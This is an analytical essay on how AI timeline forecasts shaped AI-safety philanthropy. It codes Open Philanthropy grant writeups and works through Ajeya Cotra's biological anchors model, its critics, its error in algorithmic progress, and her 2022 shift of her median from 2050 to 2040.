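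In the background section they wrote for Open Philanthropy, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal thought it plausible that "later this century" AI systems would do the vast majority of productive work more cheaply than people. This is compatible with "at least 10% by 2036", so although it sounds more distant, it doesn't show that anyone's timeline had lengthened. Beckstead and Bergal also warned that their section might not represent the whole organisation's views. They may also have chosen a mild claim that academics who had never thought about AI risk could accept.

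Open Philanthropy listed the language models GPT-2 and GPT-J, along with paid access to OpenAI's larger models, as tools that applicants could use. It did not cite those models as reasons to expect AI sooner. But AI progress had made certain projects possible, such as testing whether a language model's answers reflect the information it has learned. The plan to study risks from large neural networks also suggests that recent results had affected Open Philanthropy's view of what advanced AI would be like, even if not its view of when such AI would come.

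Open Philanthropy had asked members of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, to comment on a draft. The draft limited funding to $750,000 per project and set a deadline of 1 December. The later increase to $1 million shows that the terms could change during drafting, but not why they did.

The total for the eventual awards, in April 2022, is also hard to check because the published figures differ. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gives $14,459,002. Another version from Open Philanthropy gives $15,700,072, and Good Ventures' page of the same title gives $16,604,737, about 15% more than the lowest figure. Some versions list more recipients, which suggests that Open Philanthropy added grants after its first announcement, so a total for 2022 may depend on when somebody downloaded the figures.

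### Coding the documents

The table shows which reasons appear in the text of these 13 documents, excluding any posts they link to. "Partly" means a reason appears only vaguely, conditionally or in passing, and a dash means it does not appear. "Neglectedness" means few others work on the problem, while "room for funding" means the recipient could use more money than others were offering.

| Document | Amount | Timeline | Recent AI result | People or research | Neglectedness | Room for funding | Influence over a laboratory | Field-building |
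|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, Aug 2016 | $500,000 | Against | – | Mixed | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| CHAI, Aug 2016 | $5,555,550 | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | $32,000 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, Mar 2017 | $30,000,000 | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| MIRI, Oct 2017 | $3,750,000 | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| CSET, Jan 2019 | $55,000,000 | Partly | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | Partly |
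| MIRI, Feb 2019 | $2,652,500 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| MIRI, Feb 2020 | $7,703,750 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Governance review, 2020–21 | No single sum | Partly | – | – | Partly | – | – | Yes |
| CHAI, 2021 | $11,955,246 | – | – | – | – | – | – | Partly |
| Redwood, 2021 | $9,420,000 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Request for proposals, Oct 2021 | Up to $1,000,000 each | Partly | – | – | – | – | – | – |
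| Redwood, Aug 2022 | $10,700,000 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Some of these codes are debatable. Open Philanthropy knew of no other likely large funder for CHAI. The table codes this as room for funding, but it could also be coded as neglectedness. The 2019 and 2020 MIRI rows are blank even though both texts refer to earlier arguments. Coding those arguments would add most of the reasons from 2016, including the timeline that counted against MIRI.

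No document gives a recent AI result as a reason for spending. This counts against the forecast-update account if one expects funders to cite such results when they make a grant. But the early writeups link to a May 2016 post in which Karnofsky had already discussed ImageNet and AlphaGo, so there was little reason to describe them again for every recipient.

A timeline is clearly a reason for only one grant in the table, the one to OpenAI, but that grant makes up about 22% of the $137 million total. Adding the CSET grant, for which the reference to fast progress is conditional, raises the share to about 62%. The table covers mostly large or much-discussed grants, so neither percentage is a good estimate for Open Philanthropy's whole AI programme.

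A blank cell is weaker evidence when the writeup is short. As an invented example, suppose a forecast influences half of all grants, and funders writing long writeups mention it in 30% of the cases where it mattered and 10% of the cases where it didn't. A mention then raises the probability that the forecast mattered from 50% to 75%, while the lack of one lowers it only to about 44%. In two-sentence writeups, the rates might be 2% and 1%, and the lack of a mention would leave the probability at almost 50%. For this reason, the blank Redwood rows are almost no evidence about whether timelines influenced those grants.

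Counting many blank rows together adds little evidence either, because most of them come from the same habit of writing short pages. Open Philanthropy explained its grants most fully in 2016 and 2017, so a forecast that changed after 2019 could have affected tens of millions of dollars without being mentioned in these texts. On its programme page, Open Philanthropy says only that AI might make substantial progress in "the coming decades", and warns that confident forecasts may be impossible.

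### Smaller funders

The Long-Term Future Fund explained individual grants in regular reports, each covering over a dozen recipients, so a single row per report would mean little. Its *April 2019* report covers $875,150 for 21 recipients. The fund had already closed applications when a donor unexpectedly gave it about $715,000, equal to about 82% of what it then paid out. It reopened applications for two weeks because of that donation, whatever its managers believed about AI.

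According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report, which covers $415,697 in grants to 13 recipients, the manager most enthusiastic about each grant usually wrote the explanation. The explanations therefore lean towards the advocate's reasons and may omit colleagues' doubts. Their length depended partly on how much time each manager had. In the fund's report the following spring, Oliver Habryka wrote that his explanations were less detailed because the pandemic had upset his plans and he was spending less time on the fund.

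The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) report puts that round at $488,350. The total included $65,000 to make Metaculus more useful to other organisations, and a funder can pay for better forecasts like this without having settled on a forecast of its own.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund published even less about why it chose particular sums. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* attributes the amounts to numerical estimates, by the funder and its recommenders, of how much good extra money would do at each organisation. A recommender who expects AI soon could give a higher number to a group that can act quickly, but the final sum would not show whether she had. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021) predicted $8 million to $12 million in grants for the late 2021 round and referred applicants to Tallinn's list of priorities.

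Tallinn explained his total giving more clearly than his individual grants. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020) covers his giving from 2020 to 2024. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025) gives his minimum for 2024 as 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. The lowest price was $2,100, so he had committed to give $42 million, and his donations funded $51 million of grants. If the lowest price had been $1,050, his minimum would have halved with no change in his AI timeline. The formula did not determine how much of the money went to AI safety, or the $9 million he gave above the minimum.

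## The 2020 biological anchors report and its use by its funder

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, put online a draft forecast of when transformative AI would arrive and asked for feedback. The draft was more than 200 pages long, at a time when Open Philanthropy explained most of its grants only briefly. Karnofsky had earlier given transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, relying mainly on the private judgement of a few advisers. Cotra published a model, with a spreadsheet in which readers could change her inputs.

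### What the model calculates

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research, Cotra defined transformative AI more precisely as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of about every 25. She couldn't forecast this directly, so she asked when somebody could afford to train a single "transformative model", a program that would have this effect if people ran many copies of it.

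The model compares two quantities. The number of arithmetic operations needed to train such a program falls each year as researchers improve their algorithms. The number that the biggest spender can afford rises as computation gets cheaper and budgets grow. The probability that training is affordable in year t is

Pr[ R / A(t) ≤ D(t) × S(t) ]

where R is the number of operations needed with the methods of 2020, A(t) is how many times more efficient algorithms have become, D(t) is the number of operations a dollar buys, and S(t) is the most that anyone will spend on one training run. Cotra gave R a probability distribution covering about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). For the other three she used a single value for each year.

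### Six estimates of the computation needed

Cotra based her estimate of R on the human brain. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that a brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires roughly once a second, and he counted each firing as one to ten operations. Cotra assumed a transformative model would need ten times as many operations a second, because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones.

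Three of her six "biological anchors" assume that developers train a neural network of about this size. For these, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the formula

training operations = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the 10¹⁶ operations the model performs to process what a person would process in a second. P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network), which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴. K × P^α is the number of times the model needs feedback during training, and the constants K and α come from research on how the need for data grows with a network's size. H, the "effective horizon length", is the number of seconds the model must act before it gets useful feedback.

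The horizon length, H, was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A language model predicting text gets feedback after every word, while a program playing the strategy game StarCraft may get none until it wins or loses ten minutes later. Cotra thought that developers could use short-horizon training to automate customer service calls. But a transformative model might need abilities that evolution shaped over generations lasting years, and training those could require feedback on a similar timescale. She considered horizons from one second to several years plausible, and split the range into three anchors.

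The lifetime anchor is based on the number of operations a brain performs between birth and age 32, about 10²⁴, raised because machines learn less efficiently than children. The evolution anchor is based on the computation done by every animal brain since the first neurons. It assumes that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and treats the average one as a nematode worm. The genome anchor assumes that a network has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but a very long horizon.

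The medians in the table come from Epoch AI's summary of the report. Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI. The last column is a rough calculation from Cotra's inputs, using the method in the worked example below.

| Anchor | Basis | Median operations needed | Rough year affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing to adulthood | 10²⁸ | 2029 |
| Short-horizon network | Feedback within 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 2041 |
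| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 2044 |
| Medium-horizon network | Feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2048 |
| Long-horizon network | Feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 2058 or later |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 2075 or later |

Cotra put 65% of her probability on the three network anchors, including 30% on the medium horizon. She gave the genome and evolution anchors 10% each and the lifetime anchor 5%. The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all of the anchors' compute estimates were too low.

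She told Filan that choosing these weights was the most subjective part of the exercise, and nearly all the criticism she had received concerned them. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because it implies that training a transformative model was already cheap in 2020. If such a model cost only $1 million, somebody would very probably have built one. She did not count the absence of such a model as evidence against a cost of $30 billion.

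### One anchor worked through

The medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴ operations. Cotra assumed that in 2025 the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion and a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶. The requirement is 75 million times larger, or about 26 doublings.

Three trends close the gap. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years and spending doubles over the same period, each contributing 0.4 doublings a year. Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, which adds 0.33 if the value is three years. The total is 1.13 doublings a year, so closing the gap takes about 23 years and training becomes affordable in 2048.

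This date is slightly too early, because in the full model the trends slow down as they approach their limits. Spending, for example, cannot exceed about 1% of the largest economy's output. Epoch AI puts the doubling time for spending at two years rather than 2.5, but spending then reaches its limit sooner, so the date barely changes.

At these rates, a tenfold change in the requirement moves the date by about three years. The anchors that require less compute than the medium-horizon anchor have about a third of the weight combined, and the medium-horizon anchor has another 30%, so the overall median falls close to the medium-horizon date. The full model gives a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Its median was 2052 or 2053, depending on the version, and Cotra rounded it to 2050.

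### The figure for 2036, four years on

Cotra told Filan that the model gave about a 20% chance by 2036. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a forum post that checked several forecasts against their sources, puts her best guess at 18%, with 2% on her conservative inputs and 45% on her aggressive ones. She thought the model somewhat overstated the chance of early arrival, because regulation or other unforeseen obstacles could cause delays, so her own estimate for 2036 was probably a little below 18%.

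Karnofsky's "at least 10%" is a minimum, so a figure between 15% and 20% does not contradict it. That figure is still higher than 10% carried forward. If transformative AI had a 10% chance of arriving between 2016 and 2036, spread evenly, then after four years without it the chance of arrival by 2036 would be about 8%. Cotra's work roughly doubled Karnofsky's estimate if his real figure in 2016 was close to his minimum, but barely changed it if his real figure was 20%. He never published anything more precise than the minimum, so the size of any revision is unknown.

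Karnofsky had also been fairly confident in 2016 that a thorough investigation would support his minimum. Cotra's report is the closest thing to a test of that prediction, and its result supported him, but the test wasn't independent. Cotra worked for the same organisation, and she told Filan that staff already suspected the chance was at least 10%. The project also grew out of discussions with Christiano and Amodei, who had been one of the advisers behind Karnofsky's minimum. But the model could have produced an estimate below that minimum, since Cotra's conservative inputs gave a result far below 10%.

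A second Open Philanthropy report, by another of Cotra's colleagues, used much less information. It estimated the probability of such AI using only how long people had been trying to build it and how much effort they had put in. The result was 8% by 2036, just under the minimum. Cotra treated this method as a sanity check on her own, and the gap between 8% and 18% is small given how uncertain both estimates are.

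The report therefore seems to have confirmed Karnofsky's earlier forecast more than it revised it. In 2021 he described the model's result as more than 10% by 2036, close to his wording five years earlier, so his public statements gave little sign of any change.

### The small role of AI milestones

Filan asked Cotra why she had studied biology rather than extrapolating from what AI could already do. She replied that people cannot agree on what to measure. One person says AI has automated 0.1% of jobs and concludes that human-level AI is a thousand years away, while another says AI has solved vision, hearing and language, so only a few years remain. She thought such forecasters were usually too confident in their own choice of measure, whereas computation at least has a standard unit.

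The model depends very little on impressive AI results. Cotra said that somebody could have made the basic argument decades earlier, since rough estimates of the brain's computation and of how much data a model needs were already available. She made her distributions wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress in either direction would not change the overall forecast much.

Recent AI research did affect some inputs. The estimate of how much data a network needs drew on measurements of language models, and OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had since extended the same pattern to larger networks. But Cotra took AI's limited commercial success as evidence that transformative AI was not yet nearly affordable, because if it were, slightly weaker systems should already have been making a lot of money.

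Cotra also described a result that would change her mind. Suppose a puzzle game takes a skilled person an hour per level and gives no score until the end. If developers could train a program to play it with far less computation than an hour-long horizon implies, she would put much more weight on the anchors that require less computation. This is unusually helpful for testing the forecast-update account because she specified the milestone in advance. By her standard, an obscure result on a puzzle game could shorten a timeline by years, even though a famous victory like AlphaGo's need not shorten it at all.

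### What Open Philanthropy wanted from a forecast

Cotra told Filan that the most important question for Open Philanthropy's decisions was whether there was a good case for a "tens of percent" chance of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years. If there was, the organisation would give more money to AI relative to other existential risks, and more to existential risks relative to its other causes. It could also make more specific bets, because it would have a good idea of which institutions would build the technology and what kind of system they would use. A worked-out argument would also help it persuade others.

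She then said that if the forecast had put the earliest plausible date 30 or 40 years away, Open Philanthropy would have put more into programmes that take a generation to pay off, such as working with high-school students, trying to influence political parties, and teaching the public to reason better. She said it would also have talked less about AI, and would have been less interested in the machine learning researchers of 2021 than in people whose children might become AI researchers.

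That would have been a larger change than any the actual result justified, because Open Philanthropy had already been "interim betting on" early arrival before Cotra finished. The research could have redirected a great deal of money, but it ended up supporting the existing plan. Annual spending records would show no effect from such a forecast, even if the funder had taken it very seriously.

The median mattered to Open Philanthropy as well. In an online question session (Cotra 2021, *AMA*), Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster whose own median was about 2032, asked whether moving everyone from 2050 to 2032 would make much difference to what they did. Cotra answered that it would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities, and that staff were working on projects that might convince them of much shorter timelines. This is good evidence that the organisation wanted to be able to update its forecast,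 but it doesn't show how much money an update would have moved.

### The last dollar

Cotra was also trying to estimate how much good Open Philanthropy would do with the last dollar it spent on reducing existential risk, a calculation that could have linked forecasts to budgets more directly. A dollar spent today leaves one less to spend at the end, so the organisation should fund any grant that does more good per dollar than the last dollar would and refuse any that does less.

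Suppose staff expect the last $1 million they spend to do 10 units of good. They would approve a $1 million grant worth 12 units and reject one worth 8. If they come to believe that AI may arrive before they have spent all their money, they might lower that estimate to 7 units, and they should then approve both grants. Total spending would rise because of a forecast, but neither grant's writeup would need to mention a date.

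Cotra had made some crude estimates of this kind before she began the report. In 2021 she was trying to improve them, but told Filan that this had turned out to be "really hard". Open Philanthropy therefore had a method for using a timeline to set its budget, but was still working out the key number.

### An unofficial report with an influential reader

Cotra labelled each part of the report as a work in progress that did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she wrote that the conclusions don't reflect that view "yet" and asked readers not to circulate graphs without their context. She later told Filan that she left it as a draft because she was burned out after working on it for so long, and because some people she respected feared that a polished version would attract investment to AI development. Neither reason suggests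 that her colleagues rejected the conclusions.

Karnofsky, at least, used the report in forming his own view. His December 2021 *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* called the method the biggest "non-trust-based input" into his thinking about timelines. He did not say that he relied any less on his technical advisers, but he could now point to an argument that outsiders could examine. He explained it to a general audience that year in *Forecasting transformative AI*, an article on his blog Cold Takes.

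Epoch AI wrote in 2022 that people had used the report's results in AI governance work, and that the report had probably had a major influence on the views of many safety researchers. If so, it may have affected applications for funding as well as decisions about them.

It is much harder to connect the report to a particular budget. Cotra mentioned one follow-up project, in which a grantee was collecting data on how quickly algorithms had improved, but this was research on forecasting rather than on safety. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grants to CHAI and Redwood Research were far larger and came after the draft, but their short writeups contain no timeline. Cotra's account of what a forecast would change is therefore better evidence than any grant document. It supports the claim that Open Philanthropy allocated money partly on the basis of timelines, but not the stronger charge, which critics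 made in 2025, that this report controlled the funding.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

The report attracted so much argument that by July 2022 Aldred had compiled a guide to the summaries, responses and rebuttals, *AI timelines by bio anchors* (Aldred, 2022). The best-known criticism came from Yudkowsky in late 2021. He thought the whole approach was mistaken because the anchors had little to do with how people would build advanced AI. He also expected a new paradigm that nobody could represent as a steady improvement in existing algorithms. If deep learning would only succeed in the 2050s, he expected researchers to find something better in the 30 years before then.

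Karnofsky replied that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. Her report estimated when one expensive route to transformative AI would become affordable, and did not predict that developers would take it. In a separate post, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses critics had identified but still found the method useful.

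His reply supports his 2016 decision. If brute-force training has a reasonable chance of being affordable by 2036, the possibility of a cheaper method makes early arrival more likely and strengthens the case for funding AI safety. The reply is less useful for deciding how fast to spend, which in Cook and Corlouer's model depends heavily on the median arrival date if safety is hard. If 2050 was really closer to an upper bound, a funder that used it as the median would spend far too slowly.

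The bound also depends on a premise that some people reject. Cotra assumed that some amount of computation within her enormous range would let developers train a transformative model within a few years if they suddenly received it. As she pointed out to Filan, someone who gives this premise only a 10% chance cannot get a probability above 10% from the model for any date this century.

### The same model with other weights

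Kokotajlo accepted the framework. In the question session he called Cotra's report by far the best work on the subject and said that he explained his own timelines as "like Ajeya's, except...". But his median was about 18 years earlier than hers.

Cotra thought people could disagree about such forecasts because one person knew more facts or had modelled something in more detail, or because they weighed the same considerations differently. She attributed most of her disagreement with Kokotajlo to the last of these. He gave less weight to long training horizons than she did, and was less persuaded that the modest revenue from AI ruled out the low-compute anchors. He agreed that low revenue was a reason to doubt them, but thought deep learning's recent successes and the sums companies were investing mostly offset it.

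Cotra's lowest median for a network, which assumes the shortest horizons, is about 10³¹ operations. In the worked example, using this instead of the medium-horizon figure moves the date from 2048 to 2038, even with every trend unchanged. The model made clear where two careful people disagreed, but a funder couldn't use it to decide which of them to believe.

David Roodman, one of Cotra's colleagues, reviewed an early draft in April 2020, and *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* later made his review more widely known. He objected mainly to her "ecumenical" way of combining the anchors, which gives some weight to every hypothesis. The choice of method has a large effect on the estimated chance of early arrival, which mattered most to Open Philanthropy.

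Suppose one anchor gives a training requirement of 10³² operations and another gives 10³⁶, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. If they are rival hypotheses with equal weight, as in Cotra's method, the chance that the true requirement is below 10³¹ is about 16%. If they are independent measurements of the same quantity, they combine into a narrower distribution around 10³⁴, and the chance drops below 2%. Cotra's choice seems more reasonable because the anchors describe different ways training might work, and nearly all use the same estimate of the brain's computation, so their errors are not independent.

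### The input that failed

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He thought Cotra had been right about most of the difficult questions. In his view, AI had improved largely because developers used more computation, spending had grown at close to the rate she forecast, and the new paradigm Yudkowsky predicted had not appeared. Alexander still thought Yudkowsky had a sound argument for expecting advanced AI before 2050, since either fast progress in deep learning or a new paradigm would have been enough to produce it by then.

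The large error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year. Later estimates put the improvement at about 200% a year, meaning the same amount of computation achieved about three times as much each year. She had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

Cotra's main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, because researchers can work directly on a simple benchmark but not on a transformative model that nobody has built. Later research suggested instead that progress was faster at the frontier, and that it had been slow on easy tasks because researchers had already found most of the improvements.

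In the worked example, using the original 16 months would have moved the date from 2048 to 2042. Assuming a threefold improvement every year, with the spending and price assumptions unchanged, moves it to 2036. Changing the least-researched input could therefore have moved the median from the middle of the century to the year Open Philanthropy had been using as its early case since 2016.

Alexander's comparison of the overall growth rates is less clear. He writes that Cotra expected AI's effective computation to grow 3.6 times a year and that it actually grew 10.7 times. But he also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in computation before counting better algorithms, and Cotra's trends after 2025, multiplied together, give only about 2.2 times a year. Her forecast was too slow on any of these figures, but the size of the error depends on the years and inputs compared.

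Some readers had noticed this weakness earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist remarked in passing, in a complaint about computing prices, on how little evidence supported the algorithmic forecast. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, the safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn reran the model with a halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years, close to the figure in Cotra's source. He also objected that she had used single values for price and algorithmic trends, which made the model too confident. With distributions for those inputs too, the model would have assigned more probability to very early arrival.

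When Filan asked Cotra to change this input during their interview, she tested only the pessimistic case of no algorithmic progress, which lowered the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from about 20% to 12%. That was reassuring for a funder that wanted to know whether the chance was at least 10%, but it did not show how much sooner AI might arrive if progress was faster than she assumed. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median forecast to 2040.

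Transformative AI has not arrived, so Alexander's conclusion that the 2050s are no longer plausible rests on newer forecasts and on measurements of the inputs to Cotra's model. Most of those forecasts concern AGI, whereas Cotra was predicting tenfold faster economic growth, which could come years later. The error in her estimate of algorithmic progress is easier to establish, and it made her timeline longer than her framework justified.

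## GPT-3 and the shorter forecasts of 2020 to 2022

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and published a ranked list of her reasons. She worked at the field's largest funder, so the list is a rare chance to see how much of a funder's forecast update came from AI results. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, can explain the change only if its importance became clear after she made the first forecast. The model was already out when she arrived at 2050, since she did most of the work on her report between May 2019 and July 2020.

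### What GPT-3 showed

GPT-3 is a neural network with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of internet writing. Without further training, it could do arithmetic, translate, unscramble anagrams and complete analogies when given a few examples in its prompt. This ability is called *few-shot learning*.

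GPT-3's training run was large for its time but not enormous. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen estimated that it used about twice the computation of AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, and cost around $5 million. That much computation is about 3 × 10²³ operations. The lowest of Cotra's biological anchors, one human lifetime, has a median about 30,000 times higher.

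Earlier in 2020, OpenAI researchers had trained language models of many sizes and measured the *loss* of each, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Loss fell smoothly as they increased the number of parameters, the amount of data or the computation, and some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. For computation C, the relationship has the form

L(C) = (C₀/C)^a

where C₀ and a are constants fitted to the measurements. Suppose a is 0.05. Ten times the computation then lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the computation. Improvement is expensive, but a developer can predict it before paying for it.

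*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) had already reported power laws of this kind in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. It also found that better model designs lowered the error but did not appear to change the steepness of the curve.

GPT-3 tested whether loss would keep falling predictably as models grew. Gwern had suspected from other large models that the curve was starting to bend, and that further scaling would be hard to justify by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size, and its loss still followed the trend. Its few-shot learning was a separate surprise, because nobody could have predicted it from a graph of loss.

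Few people treated GPT-3 as a milestone at first. Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalled that the paper appeared on 28 May 2020 "to no fanfare", and that the usual reaction was disappointment that a model over 100 times larger had made such modest gains on standard tests. Interest grew once OpenAI let some outsiders try the model. Any influence GPT-3 had on funding is therefore unlikely to show up as a jump in June 2020.

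### The scaling hypothesis

The *scaling hypothesis*, as Gwern states it, is that simple networks and simple learning algorithms will keep gaining general ability if developers give them enough computation and varied enough data, and that this is the route to AGI. This is a much bolder claim than the scaling laws, which describe loss rather than intelligence.

Gwern argues for it roughly as follows. A small network trained on a little text can predict it with shallow tricks, such as memorising common sums. Internet-scale text contains too many sums to memorise, so a compact procedure for addition eventually predicts the text better than a list of answers. The same applies to every other regularity in the data. Few-shot learning could arise this way too, since a network trained on thousands of slightly different tasks does better with a general method for learning new ones.

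Gwern thought models with trillions of parameters were feasible on budgets of $10 million to $100 million. He gave no median year for AGI, though he expected the 2020s to be "quite interesting". He was badly wrong in thinking it unlikely that many organisations would change their research plans because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race.

One can accept the scaling laws but reject the hypothesis. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* grants that bigger models would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but predicts that little would come of it and that they would not be "smart" in any way GPT-3 wasn't. The dispute is over whether lower loss brings new abilities or only more fluent text, and the scaling curves alone can't settle it. Mathematics problems with checkable answers are a better test, and the results described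 below went heavily against the sceptical prediction.

### Cotra's new dates

*Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) drew attention to Cotra's new median. A reader worried that the title would make people think they were safe until 2040, and suggested adding the 15% chance of TAI by 2030. The table shows that the whole distribution had moved. Its dates are approximate, and Cotra expected them to be volatile.

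| Chance that transformative AI has arrived | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | 2064 | 2050 |

Her chance for 2036, the year in Karnofsky's original forecast, rose from 15% to 35%. Cotra expressed this as a ratio of odds:

(0.35/0.65) / (0.15/0.85) ≈ 3.05

In other words, everything she had seen and thought about since 2020 was three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. For 2050, the ratio was only 1.5. Her forecast therefore changed most for the early years, which matter most to a funder who believes a dollar does more good if AI comes soon.

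The numbers don't fit together perfectly. The probability rises by about 1.25 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2030, over 3 points a year until 2040, and 1 point a year in the 2040s. When readers pointed this out, Cotra said that 10% by 2026 did look a bit high and that she was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028. She defended the later drop in general terms, arguing that spending on training was rising fast from a low base, so each year of the boom brought a large increase in computation, but the boom could not last indefinitely. An organisation that based its 2027 budget on these figures would have relied on a number that Cotra was considering changing within days of publishing it.

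### Her reasons

Cotra called the post a catalogue of "fairly gradual changes" and said that no sharp change of view had prompted it. She gave seven reasons for shorter timelines, roughly in order of importance. The last column sorts them by origin.

| Order | Reason | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI that automates AI research would be enough to transform the world | New reasoning |
| 2 | The first such AI may not need to learn new skills efficiently | New reasoning |
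| 3 | Scaling up a language model to roughly brain size deserves its own anchor | New reasoning about an existing kind of model |
| 4 | Profits and automation would speed up research and spending | New reasoning and research |
| 5 | Deep learning kept improving with scale | AI results |
| 6 | Progress on some benchmarks beat the forecasts | AI results |
| 7 | Computation in 2020 was cheaper than she had assumed | Corrected input |

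In 2020, Cotra imagined that a transformative model would need to do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work of machine learning researchers and engineers would be enough. If the field needed ten more years of human work to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year. Automating one profession should also require a smaller model and less training on long tasks than automating all of them.

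The ten-year shift partly reflects a change in what she was forecasting, which makes it hard to compare with other people's. But if automated AI researchers would soon produce AI scientists, the more demanding event in her 2020 report also comes closer. One reader doubted the speed-up because experiments also need computers, and computation often limits large ones. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for computers, instant researchers would only double its speed.

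Her second reason was that she now doubted the first transformative models would need to master unfamiliar skills quickly. In 2020 she had thought they would, and that developers would have to train this ability on tasks that take a person hours or longer. These long training horizons had pushed her estimates up. She now thought the first transformative models could be coding models, trained inefficiently on vast amounts of code, that speed up AI research while doing work similar to what they had seen in training.

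Unlike Gwern, Cotra explicitly did not treat GPT-3's few-shot learning as a demonstration of learning to learn, so it probably was not the cause of this change. She argued that a bilingual person who sees two sentences translated from English to French grasps the task at once, so a model that does the same has solved only a very short learning problem. She would have been impressed by a model that trained on many video games and then played an unfamiliar one decently after a few hours, but she had seen hardly any evidence of that kind since 2020.

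Language models had a clearer influence on the third reason. Cotra's short-horizon anchor had been centred on a horizon of about 32 seconds. The new anchor uses about one second, the horizon of a model like GPT-3, which cuts the computation required by a factor of 32. At the rates in the earlier medium-horizon example, that brings the date forward by a little over four years. But Cotra already knew about language models in 2020, and she said she had thought of the new anchor then but found it less salient.

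That remark makes the table's categories less distinct than they look. In 2022, programmers were using Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, so it must have been easier to picture AI automating AI research than it had been in 2019. AI results can make an old argument more vivid without adding a premise, and a forecaster will then record the change as new thinking. The four reasons at the top of the list may therefore owe more to AI progress than Cotra's descriptions suggest.

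Cotra's fourth reason was that the trends her report had extended should steepen if AI products make money, because companies will then hire more researchers and buy more chips. AI systems that do part of the research would add to the effect. She credited the researcher Carl Shulman with the idea and Tom Davidson with research on it.

Only the fifth and sixth reasons rest on AI results. Cotra had given an 80% chance that 2020 methods would produce a transformative model if developers scaled them up by a large but not astronomical amount. Progress in deep learning could have stalled by 2022 but didn't, which made her modestly more confident. She was "pretty unsure how much" the surprising benchmark scores should change her forecast, and thought she might not have updated enough on them.

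The last item corrects one of her earlier assumptions rather than reflecting a discovery about AI. In 2020, a dollar bought nearly ten times as much useful computation as she had assumed. In the same worked example, this correction alone shortens the forecast by about three years.

### Updates in the other direction

Cotra also listed a few reasons for longer timelines, though she thought they were much weaker. She was surprised that language models were still mostly a novelty. She had expected personal assistants that wrote emails and did simple shopping, and coding assistants that excited people more than Codex did.

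Another reason was a 2022 scaling result, known as Chinchilla after the model DeepMind trained to test it. Cotra's report had assumed that the data a network needs grows as N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters. The new result implied that it should grow in proportion to N. If both rules give the same data requirement for a network the size of GPT-3, the new one requires about 4.4 times as much data for the brain-sized network in her report, which delays the worked example by nearly two years.

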